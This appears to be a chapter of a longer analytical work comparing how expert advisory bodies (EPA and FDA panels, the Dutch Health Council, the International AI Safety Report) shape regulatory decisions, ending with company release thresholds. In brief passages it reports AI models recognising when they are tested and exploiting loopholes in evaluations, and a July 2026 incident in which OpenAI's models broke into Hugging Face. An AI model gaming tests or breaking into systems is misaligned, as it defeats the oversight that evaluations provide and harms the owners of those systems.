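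Wagner held the charade partly responsible for the slow pace of regulation. She calculated that by 1987 agencies had issued fewer than 15% of the necessary standards under laws that required a scientific basis. Laws that based limits on available technology had produced about three times as many standards over the same length of time. These figures show that science-based rules were slow, but they are weak evidence that the charade was a cause, because agencies would have struggled to set limits for poorly studied chemicals even if they had been entirely frank about their assumptions.

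The argument about credibility is stronger. An agency that presents its conclusion as pure science invites opponents to look for the assumptions in it, and they will find some. Each assumption then looks like an error or a deception, even if it was a reasonable choice that the agency could have defended openly, and the agency loses credibility with industry. It also loses credibility with the public by hiding its policy choices. People who live near a factory may have strong views on how much caution they want, but they can't object to a choice they don't know the agency made.

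Leaving the interested parties to expose these choices is a poor remedy. *The Perils of Relying on Interested Parties to Evaluate Scientific Quality* (Wagner 2005) warned that it leads to the "unproductive deconstruction of science", in which each side attacks whatever evidence hurts it, before judges and officials who sometimes lack the training to tell a serious flaw from a trivial one. In 1995, Wagner had proposed requiring agencies to say which parts of a standard are science and which are policy, and having courts check that they had done so accurately. *The Reverse Science Charade* (Conrad 2003), by a lawyer for the American Chemistry Council, called her 1995 article one of the most significant of the decade in its field. But the proposal also lets the parties fight in court over where the line between science and policy falls. An agency can also make the opposite mistake of calling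 a question policy when better evidence would answer it.

A later National Research Council committee returned to these problems in *Science and Decisions* (2009). It kept the four steps and the conceptual distinction, but wanted each assessment planned around the decision it would inform. Under the 1983 scheme, an agency could spend years refining an estimate before anyone asked how it would be used. The committee recommended that managers, assessors and affected groups first agree on the problem and the available options, so that assessors could concentrate on the uncertainties that would affect the choice. Managers would help frame the questions but were not to influence the assessors' findings.

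The committee kept defaults as well, and said that an agency should depart from one only when the evidence for an alternative was "clearly superior". It also asked the EPA to write down its unstated defaults. The most serious of these "missing defaults" was that agencies in practice treated unstudied chemicals as if they posed no risk. AI developers follow a similar unwritten default when they test a model for a few kinds of danger and release it without testing for others.

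## Expert panels at the FDA and the EPA

Even with default assumptions, someone has to interpret the studies on each substance. When agency staff did this alone, critics accused them of using bad science or of bending science to politics. The agencies usually responded by bringing in scientists from outside the government, whose endorsement would make the agencies' interpretation easier to believe.

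Some reformers wanted to go further and set up a "science court", which a presidential advisory task force promoted in the 1970s. Scientists would sit as judges, hear opposing experts question each other and rule only on the facts, leaving value judgments to officials. Weinberg's adversary procedures for trans-scientific questions were similar. In *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* (1993), Jasanoff compared court-like procedures with less formal ones in four cases and rejected the science court.

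Her scheme sorts procedures by who makes the initial assessment of the evidence and by whether the proceeding resembles an informal consultation or a trial. Each of her cases fits one box:

| | Informal procedure | Trial-type procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scientists assess first | Sulfites (FDA) | Aspartame (FDA) |
| Agency staff assess first | Ozone (EPA) | Alar (EPA) |

In the bottom row, agency staff prepare an assessment and an outside panel then reviews it. Jasanoff considered the bottom-right box the closest to a science court, because the panel judges a case the agency has already made. She expected the informal procedures to work better. She argued that people who negotiate over evidence tend to move towards a shared reading of it more than opponents in a trial do.

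### Sulfites and aspartame

Sulfites are preservatives that stop food from discolouring. After medical journals reported acute allergic reactions to them, including several deaths, the FDA hired a federation of biological societies to assess the danger. The federation appointed a panel whose members had almost all advised the FDA on sulfites before.

In its draft report, the panel proposed warning labels in restaurants and markets. It then held a public meeting, where consumer groups, the food industry and scientists who studied sulfites gave evidence. Afterwards the panel still thought that sulfites were safe for most people at permitted doses but posed a risk of "unpredictable severity" to sensitive people, such as some asthmatics. But it decided that labels would not protect these people everywhere they might eat, and instead recommended banning sulfites in some foods, notably the fresh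 produce on salad bars. The FDA agreed, and the partial ban met no serious opposition.

This advice would have been outside a science court's proper role, because whether to label a food or ban an additive depends on who deserves protection and at what cost. In Jasanoff's view, the panel succeeded because it mediated between views on that question instead of looking for a single correct scientific answer.

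The FDA used a Public Board of Inquiry for the sweetener aspartame instead of a formal hearing before an administrative judge. Three scientists acted as judges and heard scientist witnesses who disagreed about whether it was safe. Scientists asked all the questions, and nobody argued for a particular policy.

The board was good at finding where the experts disagreed. But critics suspected its members of disciplinary and institutional bias, and lawyers complained that its decision did not cite the record. The board concluded that the FDA needed more tests to establish whether aspartame caused brain tumours. The FDA overrode the board and approved some tabletop uses without waiting for them.

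The board's call for more tests answered a scientific question, but the FDA also had to decide whether to keep the product off the market in the meantime, and the board could offer little help with that. Overriding the board apparently did the FDA no harm, and Jasanoff suggests that the decision may have gone smoothly because the agency felt free to ignore the advice. According to ACUS, a federal body that studies administrative procedure, the FDA used such boards only twice.

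### Ozone and Alar

When the EPA reviewed its air quality standard for ozone in the late 1970s, its official advisory panel criticised the evidence and arguments for the proposed limit. The EPA then sought advice from a second, more sympathetic committee, led by a scientist known for favouring strict health protection. It also claimed that some questions, including what counts as an "adverse health effect", were matters of policy and outside the official panel's remit. This was boundary work in Gieryn's sense. The oil industry sued, and scientists and policy analysts criticised the agency. The court called the EPA's failure to consult the official panel fully a serious oversight but upheld the standard.

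In the next review, the EPA consulted its air quality committee at least twice, first on a summary of the science and later on the staff's rationale for a standard. It also let the committee discuss the borderline questions, including the meaning of "adverse health effect" and the method of risk assessment. The committee ended up backing the contested method, probably in part because the EPA had greatly improved it by then. Jasanoff concluded from meeting transcripts that the less adversarial setting had also helped win over sceptical members.

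Alar was the trade name of daminozide, a chemical that growers used to regulate plant growth. The EPA's pesticide staff concluded from animal studies that it posed a significant cancer risk and should be taken off the market promptly. The agency's Scientific Advisory Panel replied that all of those studies were flawed and that none should be used to estimate the risk numerically. The EPA felt unable to act and asked the manufacturer, Uniroyal, for new studies. Environmental groups sued to force a decision and lost on procedural grounds.

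Uniroyal's tests then appeared to confirm that the chemical caused cancer. An environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, published its own alarming assessment, based partly on studies that the panel had rejected. The public believed the group over the EPA and its advisers, and Uniroyal withdrew Alar under consumer pressure.

The panel may have been right that the studies were flawed, but a flawed experiment can still point to a real danger. By demanding better evidence before the EPA acted, the panel in effect decided who would bear the risk in the meantime. Jasanoff describes this as scientific assessment taking over the policymaker's role. Environmentalists suspected the panel of siding with industry, and the EPA had no separate policy judgment to defend.

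### Negotiating the line between science and policy

These cases support the thesis of Jasanoff's earlier book, *The Fifth Branch* (1990), which examined scientific advisers as an unofficial branch of government. As she summarises it in *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, the boundary between science and policy "is not predetermined" and takes shape as experts give advice. On this account, advice holds up better when scientists and officials negotiate which questions each group should answer. If an agency sets the boundary in advance, its opponents will attack the boundary as well as the evidence.

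There should still be limits on who can negotiate what. Jasanoff wanted the scientists' role to remain institutionally separate from the policymaker's, because a panel is valuable to an agency mainly because it can certify that the science is respectable. Her advice is almost the reverse of the Red Book's, which recommended a clear conceptual distinction but no separate organisation for assessment.

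Jasanoff therefore recommends that agencies consult early, before their staff and advisers become attached to different readings of the evidence, and preferably more than once. They should appoint scientists with a range of outlooks, but not official representatives of industry or environmental groups, who could weaken the panel's scientific authority. She admits that repeated consultation is too expensive for most programmes, and that asking a panel to make the first assessment may work only when the scientific issues are narrow. Informal balancing also gives agencies a lot of freedom to choose their advisers, so its success depends on the integrity of the staff who select them.

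Four selected cases, one for each box, are weak evidence for a general rule, and they differ in more than procedure. Sulfites had visibly made people ill soon after they ate them, while the panels on aspartame and Alar had to decide whether a substance might cause cancer, which is much harder to observe. An informal panel might have struggled with aspartame too. The ozone reviews are better evidence because the agency and the pollutant stayed the same, but the EPA changed its method as well as how it dealt with its reviewers.

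Acceptance is also a poor measure of whether advice was correct. The partial ban on sulfites could have been too weak or too strict without provoking serious opposition, especially if the people it failed to protect didn't know what had made them ill. Jasanoff cites the lack of opposition as a sign that the sulfites panel succeeded. By that measure the aspartame decision also did fairly well, though she complains that the board contributed little to it.

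Negotiation can also leave people out. The sulfites panel heard consumer groups, but in the ozone case Jasanoff describes bargaining between agency staff and committee scientists, with no comparable role for the public. Most residents' groups, unlike companies, can't afford to send experts to meeting after meeting. A compromise between those present may therefore favour industry even if everyone is honest.

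Adversarial procedure has the advantage of giving each side a reason to find the other's weak points and putting disagreements on the record, as the aspartame board did. A negotiated consensus may hide those disagreements. In the earlier example of 60 attempts with two near misses, a committee could agree to count the near misses as failures and not mention them in its report. An opposing expert would ask what happened in those two attempts.

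Opponents could be especially useful in testing AI models because they can produce new evidence, whereas a hostile reading of a rat study may only add doubt. A team rewarded for making a model succeed can show that a reassuring result came from weak elicitation, as happened with Naptime's set-up on CyberSecEval 2. This kind of competition would not settle how much risk to accept, and Jasanoff's case for negotiation is much stronger on that question. It seems best to let rivals challenge the test result and to negotiate what result would be good enough.

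### The approval of aducanumab

The FDA's most damaging recent dispute with a panel concerned aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. Drug companies run the trials, Congress sets the legal standard of evidence, and the FDA decides whether to approve the drug. The FDA can ask an advisory committee to discuss a drug in public and vote, but it doesn't have to follow the vote.

Aducanumab removes amyloid plaque, a protein deposit found in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. Biogen stopped its two large trials of the drug in March 2019, after an interim analysis indicated that they would probably fail. Further analysis suggested that the drug had helped patients in one trial, Study 302, but not in the other, Study 301. The FDA and Biogen set up a joint working group to examine the data. According to the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees' *The High Price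 of Aduhelm’s Approval* (2022), they had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in a year.

The FDA and Biogen also wrote a joint briefing document for the advisory committee. At one point FDA staff asked Biogen to take a paragraph the agency had drafted and move it into the company's section. RAPS's *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab* reported that the FDA's own statistical reviewer, Tristan Massie, saw "no compelling, substantial evidence of treatment effect or disease slowing" and called for another trial.

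The committee met on 6 November 2020. Biogen's *Update on FDA Advisory Committee’s Meeting on Aducanumab in Alzheimer’s Disease* (2020) reports the first three votes below, and Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab* reports the last.

| Question to the committee | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Study 302, viewed without regard to Study 301, give strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
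| Does Study 103, an earlier trial, give supporting evidence? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the underlying disease process? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Given all this, is it reasonable to treat Study 302 as the primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Members also accused the FDA of bias in presenting the analyses, according to BioCentury's *Aducanumab panel criticizes FDA as it rebukes Alzheimer’s candidate* (2020).

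The FDA spent nine months considering ordinary approval, which requires evidence that patients benefit. In April 2021, after an internal expert council responded unfavourably, the FDA turned to accelerated approval. This route lets it approve a drug for a serious disease based on an effect on a stand-in measure, if that effect is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run a further trial. The FDA chose the reduction in amyloid plaque as the measure and approved the drug on 7 June.

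Billy Dunn, who directed the FDA's neuroscience office, explained the decision to the committee's chair that day. Dunn acknowledged in his memo, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease* (2021), that the November meeting had not directly discussed accelerated approval. Strictly speaking, the FDA approved the drug on a different basis from the one the committee had rejected.

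The FDA had a reasonable claim to make part of this decision itself. What counts as "reasonably likely" depends partly on how much uncertainty is acceptable for patients with few alternatives, and neurologists have no special authority over that. But they know a lot about whether removing plaque slows the disease, so the FDA could have called the committee back to ask about that and then openly made its own policy judgment.

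Three members resigned within days. Joel Perlmutter objected that the FDA had approved the drug without discussing it further with the panel. Aaron Kesselheim called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history" and complained that the November meeting had "specifically excluded" the question of approval based on amyloid alone, as BNN Bloomberg's *Harvard expert quits FDA panel as Biogen drug furor grows* reported. The third, David Knopman, had not taken part in the vote because of earlier public criticism of the trial results. The committee lost a third of its members from outside government, according to WHYY's *3 experts have resigned from an FDA committee over Alzheimer’s drug approval*.

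The approval allowed Biogen to sell the drug, but few people bought it. The House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees found that several major medical centres, insurers and the Department of Veterans Affairs declined to add it to their lists of approved medicines. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, decided to cover it only for patients in approved studies. Biogen had projected peak revenue of $18 billion a year, but the drug brought in $3 million in 2021 and is now off the market.

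The weak evidence and Biogen's price of $56,000 a year also contributed to this. The FDA has overruled other negative votes with much milder consequences. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers 409 drug committee meetings from 2010 to 2021. The FDA approved 8 of 66 new drugs within a year of a negative vote. By late 2022, it had approved 20 of the 60 drugs whose negative vote was not reversed by a later one, and in many of these cases new evidence may have become available first.

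The aducanumab case was unusual because it involved a nearly unanimous vote, dissent inside the agency, close work with the company and a change of legal basis without another meeting, all together. Each gave critics a reason to doubt the FDA's impartiality as well as its judgment.

The FDA may yet prove partly right about amyloid. In September 2022 Biogen and its partner Eisai announced that another plaque-removing antibody, lecanemab, had slowed decline in a trial of 1,795 people. That result supports the general link between plaque and symptoms, but it doesn't show that aducanumab works. An agency can lose credibility because of how it reaches a decision, even if later evidence supports some of its reasoning.

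This case complicates Jasanoff's thesis but doesn't refute it. The FDA negotiated at length, but with Biogen, which stood to profit, while the agency's sceptical statisticians and outside advisers had much less influence. An internal FDA review found the early contacts with Biogen appropriate but judged the joint document a mistake, given the disagreement among the agency's offices. The FDA also kept poor records of its meetings with Biogen. Its files showed only 13, but Congress found at least 40, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Watchdog flags flaws in FDA's fast-track drug approvals*. Negotiation needs a public record of who met whom, and dissenting staff need a way to address the panel in their own words.

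### Choosing when to ask

An agency can avoid the embarrassment of overriding its advisers by not consulting them. Daval and colleagues found that the number of drug committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021, so the decline began well before aducanumab. Over the whole period, the FDA's actions matched 88% of the votes. That figure may overstate the committees' influence, because the FDA chose which drugs to send to them and how to word the questions, and advisers may sometimes have predicted what the FDA was going to do anyway.

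The FDA held even fewer meetings in 2025, with 14 across all its committees, down from 38 the year before, according to Lawrence (2026) in *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*. A senior official called the committees slow and costly and said that their members "do not do their homework". The investment bank Jefferies counted seven drug meetings that year and found that the FDA had gone against the advice in three, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. From 2020 to 2024, the FDA had gone against the advice 16% of the time. If that underlying rate had not changed, three or more disagreements in seven meetings would still occur about 9% of the time.

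The FDA also held "expert panels" on subjects it chose. It is unclear how the agency picks their members, and many panels have consisted largely of people with similar views. Craven (2026) reported in *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements* that Daval and Kesselheim argued the panels may violate the federal law on advisory committees. Ordinary advisory committees have since returned, and one met in July 2026 to vote on treatments for muscular dystrophy and melanoma, according to Al-Faruque (2026) in *This Week at FDA*. But agency officials told Lawrence that the White House must now approve new members, a process that career staff used to handle.

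If an agency consults outside experts only when it expects them to agree, the public learns little from a favourable vote. The same is true of an AI developer that chooses when to invite outside testers. Congress can limit an agency's freedom to choose when it consults outsiders. Jasanoff notes that some regulatory laws specify which decisions must go to outside reviewers and at what stage.

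## The Health Council of the Netherlands and the International AI Safety Report

The Health Council of the Netherlands and the International AI Safety Report assess other people's research and summarize for governments what it shows overall. Neither runs its own tests or can approve or ban anything, so they have influence only if governments believe them. They are further removed from decisions than an FDA or EPA panel, which advises an agency that is about to make a decision, and everyone can see whether the agency follows the advice. The main difference between the two is that the Council recommends policies and the AI report does not.

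The Health Council of the Netherlands dates from 1902. Dutch law requires it to advise the government and Parliament on "the current level of knowledge" about public health, according to the Council's *The State of Service* (2008). Ministers usually request the advice, though the Council can also choose a subject. It has about 200 members, but a temporary committee, which can include outsiders, writes each report.

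### How the Council gets its authority

Before its centenary in 2002, the Council paid three STS scholars, Wiebe Bijker, Roland Bal and Ruud Hendriks, to measure its influence on Dutch society. They planned to compare five successful reports with five failures and asked the Council's scientific staff to nominate some of each, but some reports were on both lists. In a lecture printed in Bijker, Volonté and Grasseni's *Technoscientific Dialogues* (2010), Bijker admitted that the three had rather hoped for this, because they doubted that anyone could measure influence this way. They instead studied how a report comes to succeed or fail, tracing ten reports through the archives, holding about 80 interviews and checking their conclusions with nine focus groups. The English version of their book, *The Paradox of Scientific Authority*, came out in 2009.

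The sociologist Harry Collins (2010) explains the paradox in the book's title in *Preserving a Space for Science in an Age of Democracy*. Governments need advisory committees most when the science is least certain, which is also when scientists have the weakest claim to be believed. Yet Dutch governments listen to the Council. A 1990 report for the health ministry credited this to a strict separation of science from policy. Bijker and his co-authors found no such separation in any of their cases. They argue that the Council keeps its distance from policymakers in some ways and works closely with them in others, and that it needs to do both. Their argument is close to Jasanoff's view that advisers and officials negotiate the boundary between science and policy.

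### Should pregnant women eat liver?

Bal, Hendriks and Bijker describe the case of vitamin A in liver in an article reprinted in the Health Council of the Netherlands' centenary collection, *Honderd jaar Gezondheidsraad* (2003). Reports from Finland and the United Kingdom had found very high concentrations of vitamin A in animal livers sold as food. Too much vitamin A in pregnancy can cause birth defects. Several countries, mostly in northern Europe, took steps to reduce how much liver pregnant women ate, and a scientific committee of the European Commission backed these measures. Some members of the Dutch Nutrition Council disagreed, so in June 1993 the Health Council and the Nutrition Council set up a joint committee.

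The committee soon found that it lacked crucial data. The amount of vitamin A varied greatly between livers, and there was hardly any evidence on whether eating liver had harmed human fetuses. Its members had to agree on exactly which question they were trying to answer before they could say anything more useful.

The toxicologists wanted to assume the worst until someone showed otherwise. Women could get their vitamin A from other foods, so the toxicologists saw no reason to take the risk. The doctors wanted to consider the effects of the advice too. They knew of only one published case of birth defects after eating liver, and that woman had eaten excessive amounts. They worried that a warning might frighten a great many pregnant women for very little benefit.

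The committee wanted to issue a single piece of advice, so it had to choose. After the Health Council's president intervened, it adopted the toxicologists' approach and advised women who were or might become pregnant not to eat liver products.

Council staff had consulted officials at two ministries intensively beforehand, but the advice was still badly received. On the day of publication, the health ministry announced that it would be "reticent" about the advice and had further questions. The minister, the director-general of public health and the chief inspector telephoned the next day to complain that the Council was causing needless panic. In 1995 the chairs of the two councils stood by their approach but reported that, according to new calculations, a total ban went too far and one liver product a day, on bread, was acceptable. The Council's advice later became stricter again, and its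 *Towards an adequate intake of vitamin A* (2008) upheld the advice that pregnant women should not eat liver or liver products.

The toxicologists and the doctors had the same data but disagreed about which mistake would be worse, which is a problem of inductive risk. The committee could have given the minister both answers, with the reasons for each. That would have left the value judgment to an elected politician, although someone would still have had to give pregnant women one clear instruction. The case also counts against a simple reading of Jasanoff's advice to consult early, because the committee talked to officials before publishing and still misjudged what their minister would accept.

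### Who sits on a committee

The Council has no fixed rule for choosing between neutral experts and people involved in a dispute. For reports on zinc and on lifting heavy loads by hand, it appointed people who had stayed out of the public argument, to make the subject less political. For a report on dyslexia, it recruited people from the rival camps because the committee needed their knowledge of practice.

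Patients and affected organisations usually take part through hearings. *Democratisation of scientific advice* (Bal, Bijker and Hendriks, 2004) describes these hearings as carefully staged. The invited groups explain their position, and the committee avoids debating with them. Occasionally, a patient joins a committee after an interview with the Council's president. Decisions about who takes part, and how, partly settle what counts as science. According to Collins, the Council both conducts a scientific discussion and gives it legitimacy.

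In the book, Bijker and his co-authors propose a more systematic way to decide whom to include. They sort problems into four kinds, each calling for a wider group than the one before. The table gives their examples from nanotechnology, and the last column applies the scheme to AI.

| Kind of problem | Example from nanotechnology | Who should take part | Similar question about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
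| Simple: the evidence is clear | Particles that break down | Specialists in the field | Did the model complete this task? |
| Complex: many known factors interact | Effects on farming in poor countries | Experts from other fields too | Which obstacles would this skill remove for an attacker? |
| Uncertain: the evidence is incomplete | Whether tiny particles of silver are toxic | Affected groups too | Has elicitation found the model's limit? |
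| Ambiguous: people disagree about the goal | Memory chips in the brain | The general public, from the start | How much risk of misuse is acceptable? |

Collins likes this scheme because it brings the public in where values are at stake without asking for a public vote on toxicology. But someone has to decide which row a problem belongs in, and people can dispute that decision in the same way. The liver question was at least uncertain, so affected groups should have had a part in answering it. Bal, Hendriks and Bijker mention toxicologists, doctors and officials in their account of the committee, but no pregnant women.

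### Private meetings and one public voice

Council committees meet in private. A Council secretary told Bal and colleagues that this was "a way to resist lobbying" and that it encouraged members to speak frankly. Specialists from different fields also need to be able to say something foolish outside their own subject, or to change their minds. Since 1997, outsiders have been able to ask for information about a committee's work. The Council responded by preparing summaries of its minutes for the public and keeping the full minutes private.

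Bal and colleagues defend this arrangement, arguing that the Council must speak with one voice to be credible and that showing temporary disagreements would obscure the eventual consensus. In return, the Council offers what they call substantive transparency, which lets readers of a report follow the committee's reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion.

Their own findings weaken this defence. In most of the ten cases, the committee reached its conclusions early, often in the first three months of a process that took more than a year. Members spent most of the remaining time improving the argument. The published steps are therefore a justification for a conclusion the committee had already reached. Readers can still check whether the argument is sound, but they can't tell how close the committee came to a different answer, which a minister would want to know.

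The Council has sometimes published its disagreements. Its 1989 report on heredity recorded that members were divided over whether research on human embryos was acceptable. Later reports on the subject mention no division. The members may have come to agree, or later committees may have had different members, but readers cannot tell which.

The pressure to agree can be stronger in an emergency. *The Role of Scientific Expertise in COVID-19 Policy-making*, which compares four European countries, covers a separate Dutch body, the Outbreak Management Team. The paper found that the team's chairman made members speak with one voice, which left little room for minority views, while he had close contacts with ministers.

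The evidence that privacy produces authority is fairly weak. The Council paid for the study, and the study did not compare the Council with a similar body that met in public. Collins, who is sympathetic, adds the condition that representatives of the public should sometimes observe private debates, even if what they hear has to stay secret for a while.

### When the disagreement gets out

Bal and colleagues took the idea of a front stage and a backstage partly from Stephen Hilgartner's *Science on Stage* (2000), a study of the US National Academy of Sciences. Hilgartner treats expert advice as theatre, in which the finished report is the performance and the drafts, arguments and reviewers' objections stay backstage. He explains in *Enter advisers, stage left, with facts* (Times Higher Education) that advisory bodies manage what their audiences see. This need not involve deceit, since any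 committee has to turn months of argument into something people can read.

The book compares three Academy reports on diet and health. One was a proposed revision of the recommended dietary allowances, the official American guide to how much of each nutrient people need. The committee wanted to lower the figures for vitamins A and C, and the Academy's reviewers objected. Neither side gave way, and in 1985 the Academy declined to publish the report. The draft had already leaked, so the public could see two groups of Academy experts contradict each other, and the argument became as much about the Academy's motives as about vitamins.

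A leak like this does more damage to an institution that presents itself as unanimous. If the Academy had routinely published its reviewers' objections, a disagreement over two vitamins would have been much less of a story. Benowitz's *Suit Puts Focus On Advisory Panel Consensus-Building* describes a later lawsuit that threatened to open the Academy's committee proceedings to the public. In 1997, Congress passed a compromise that let committees keep deliberating in private but required the Academy to name their members and hold its information-gathering meetings in public.

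### The International AI Safety Report

The AI report grew out of the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK led 28 countries and the European Union in launching the report, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). As host, the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, to produce it. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says the UK will provide the secretariat, based at its AI Security Institute, until the countries agree on a permanent home.

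The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its Expert Advisory Panel. The published list of nominators includes China but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are. Panel members comment on drafts and, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page on the panel, promote the findings at home. Bengio and a team of more than 30 writers decide what goes into the report. The panel has no regulatory role, unlike the European Union's scientific panel, which can formally alert the regulator to a dangerous model.

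The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) summarises the principles for the International AI Safety Report. Under these principles, the report summarises the scientific literature on what AI systems can do and what risks they pose, and makes no specific policy recommendations. It should explain where and why experts disagree. Contributors should try to reach a consensus, but they can note dissenting views if differences remain.

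This is more open than the Dutch practice, at least on paper. The 2026 edition explains, for example, that some economists expect new jobs to offset those lost to AI while others expect lower employment and wages. It also gives four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, from stagnation to acceleration. The introduction is vaguer about disagreements among its own contributors, who "differ on some points". The *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, a newer body set up by the United Nations, is similarly vague. It represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. This protects the members, but readers can't find out which findings they disputed.

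### What the AI report says about evaluations

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in the world. Tests often overstate a model's practical usefulness, because real work is messier than a test, but they can also miss dangerous capabilities. The report concludes that reliable safety testing before release has become harder since the first edition, because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them.

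The International AI Safety Report's main example of tests affecting decisions concerns biological weapons. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. These companies treated an inconclusive result as a reason for caution, as the toxicologists did with liver. The report also says it is hard to tell how much the need for materials and equipment still holds novices back. Its evidence can't settle whether the companies overreacted or did too little.

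The writers also struggle to keep up. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, introduced shorter "Key Updates" between editions. According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, the second update, in November 2025, found that the number of companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled that year, but that it was uncertain how well the frameworks worked. The February edition, which used evidence published before December 2025, stated that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control for good. That July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The break-in fell well short of a permanent loss of control, but an official relying on the February text would not have known that models could do it.

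### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues say they want to help policymakers with an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects arrives slowly. A government that acts early may adopt measures that prove needless, ineffective or even harmful, and may then be stuck with them. But waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

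STS scholars call a related problem the Collingridge dilemma, which Bijker discusses in relation to nanotechnology. While a technology is new, governments can still steer it but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, it may be too well established to change. The AI version differs slightly because it also includes the danger that a bad *rule* becomes established.

To see how much this matters, suppose that the precaution from the first worked example costs 1 unit a year and prevents a yearly loss of 100, and that waiting a year will settle whether the danger is real. If the government can drop the precaution after that year, the threshold is still 1%, so it should act if *q*, the probability that the danger is real, is higher than 1%.

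Now suppose that a rule, once adopted, stays in force for ten years even if it proves useless. Acting now still costs 1 unit in the first year if the danger is real, but it costs 10 units if it isn't. The government should act if

100*q* > *q* + 10(1 − *q*), so *q* > 10/109 ≈ 9.2%.

The difficulty of repealing the rule raises the required probability about ninefold, even though the danger and the evidence are the same. A rule that expires unless legislators renew it would bring the figure back down to 1%. Governments can therefore ease the dilemma through how they write laws, without any new science. The calculation assumes that one year of research will give a clear answer, which is optimistic for rare and severe harms. If a year of research won't settle the question, the case for waiting is much weaker.

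For many of these risks, conclusive evidence of safety will never arrive, as Weinberg argued about radiation, though the word "conclusive" suggests that the wait for it would end. Governments therefore have to decide how much evidence is enough, which California's legislators and their critics have argued over at length.

### Can the writers stay out of policy?

Choosing what the report covers is partly a policy decision. The 2025 edition covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition dropped these to concentrate on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues sensibly argue that a careful summary is most useful at the frontier, where uncertainty is greatest, and that the United Nations panel can cover broader concerns. But officials have limited time, and those who read only this report on AI will now read a good deal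 about biological weapons and nothing comparable about discrimination. Someone who thinks discrimination is more urgent could fairly call the new scope a political choice, even if the reasons for it were scientific.

The wording of uncertainty has a similar effect. The model in the first example failed all 60 attempts. Evaluators could truthfully write that they "found no evidence of the capability", which suggests release, or that they "could not rule out a success rate of nearly 5%", which suggests caution.

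The International AI Safety Report also comes close to giving advice in places. One heading in the 2026 summary says that layering several safeguards "offers more robust risk management". This is an empirical claim and probably correct, but most readers would also see it as a suggestion to layer safeguards. In a foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw says that the report highlights evaluations, capability thresholds and "if-then" commitments as practical ways to reduce serious failures. He evidently took the report as support for particular policies.

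The rule against recommendations still does some good because it lets experts nominated by governments with very different AI policies comment on the same text. It also lets a government accept the evidence on cyberattacks without committing itself to a law. The writers inevitably influence policy, but they mostly avoid telling governments how much risk to accept.

### The price of privacy and of silence

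Secrecy makes different people distrust the Dutch council and the AI report. A Dutch patients' group may suspect that a committee ignored its evidence, and it can't check the full minutes. Critics of the AI industry may worry more about companies' influence on the report. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed drafts of the 2026 edition, which lists reviewers' names but not their comments. Their staff know the models better than anyone, so excluding them would be a mistake, but they also have an interest in how the report describes their tests. The IPCC publishes reviewers' comments, with the authors' replies, after a report is finished. The AI report could do the same, except where a comment contains dangerous technical details. Reviewers might be less frank, but companies would find it harder to soften a finding unnoticed.

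Declining to give advice has a different drawback. In a 1982 report on euthanasia, the Health Council set out the arguments about the government's role without saying whether euthanasia should be allowed. Critics complained that readers had to draw their own conclusions. Leaving the conclusions to readers may be right for an advisory body on a moral question, but it is less satisfactory for an official who must soon decide whether a company may release a model that might help novices make biological weapons. That official can learn from the AI report that several companies in the same position added safeguards, but not whether those safeguards are good enough for release.

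The International AI Safety Report could be more useful, still without making recommendations, if it said which test results would justify release at each level of acceptable risk. The liver committee could have advised its minister in the same way. For AI, this would require estimates of how test results relate to actual harm, and few exist because of the evaluation gap. If the writers supplied their own estimates, they would have to defend them to more than 30 nominating governments and organisations, some of which might prefer a vaguer report.

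## Company thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI

The International AI Safety Report leaves others to decide which test results are good enough for release. Few governments have decided, so the companies that build the models do it themselves, under frameworks they wrote. An AI company with a safety framework usually runs the tests, sets the threshold and decides whether its model has reached it, whereas Biogen only ran the trials of the drug aducanumab.

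Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them. (GovAI is a research centre that studies AI governance.)

### How a threshold leads to safeguards

In early 2025 Anthropic's policy matched capability thresholds to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until then, Anthropic had released every model under ASL-2, which included training the model to refuse dangerous requests and protecting its weights from opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 required defences against persistent misuse and skilled non-state thieves. A model would need ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or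 nuclear weapons, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

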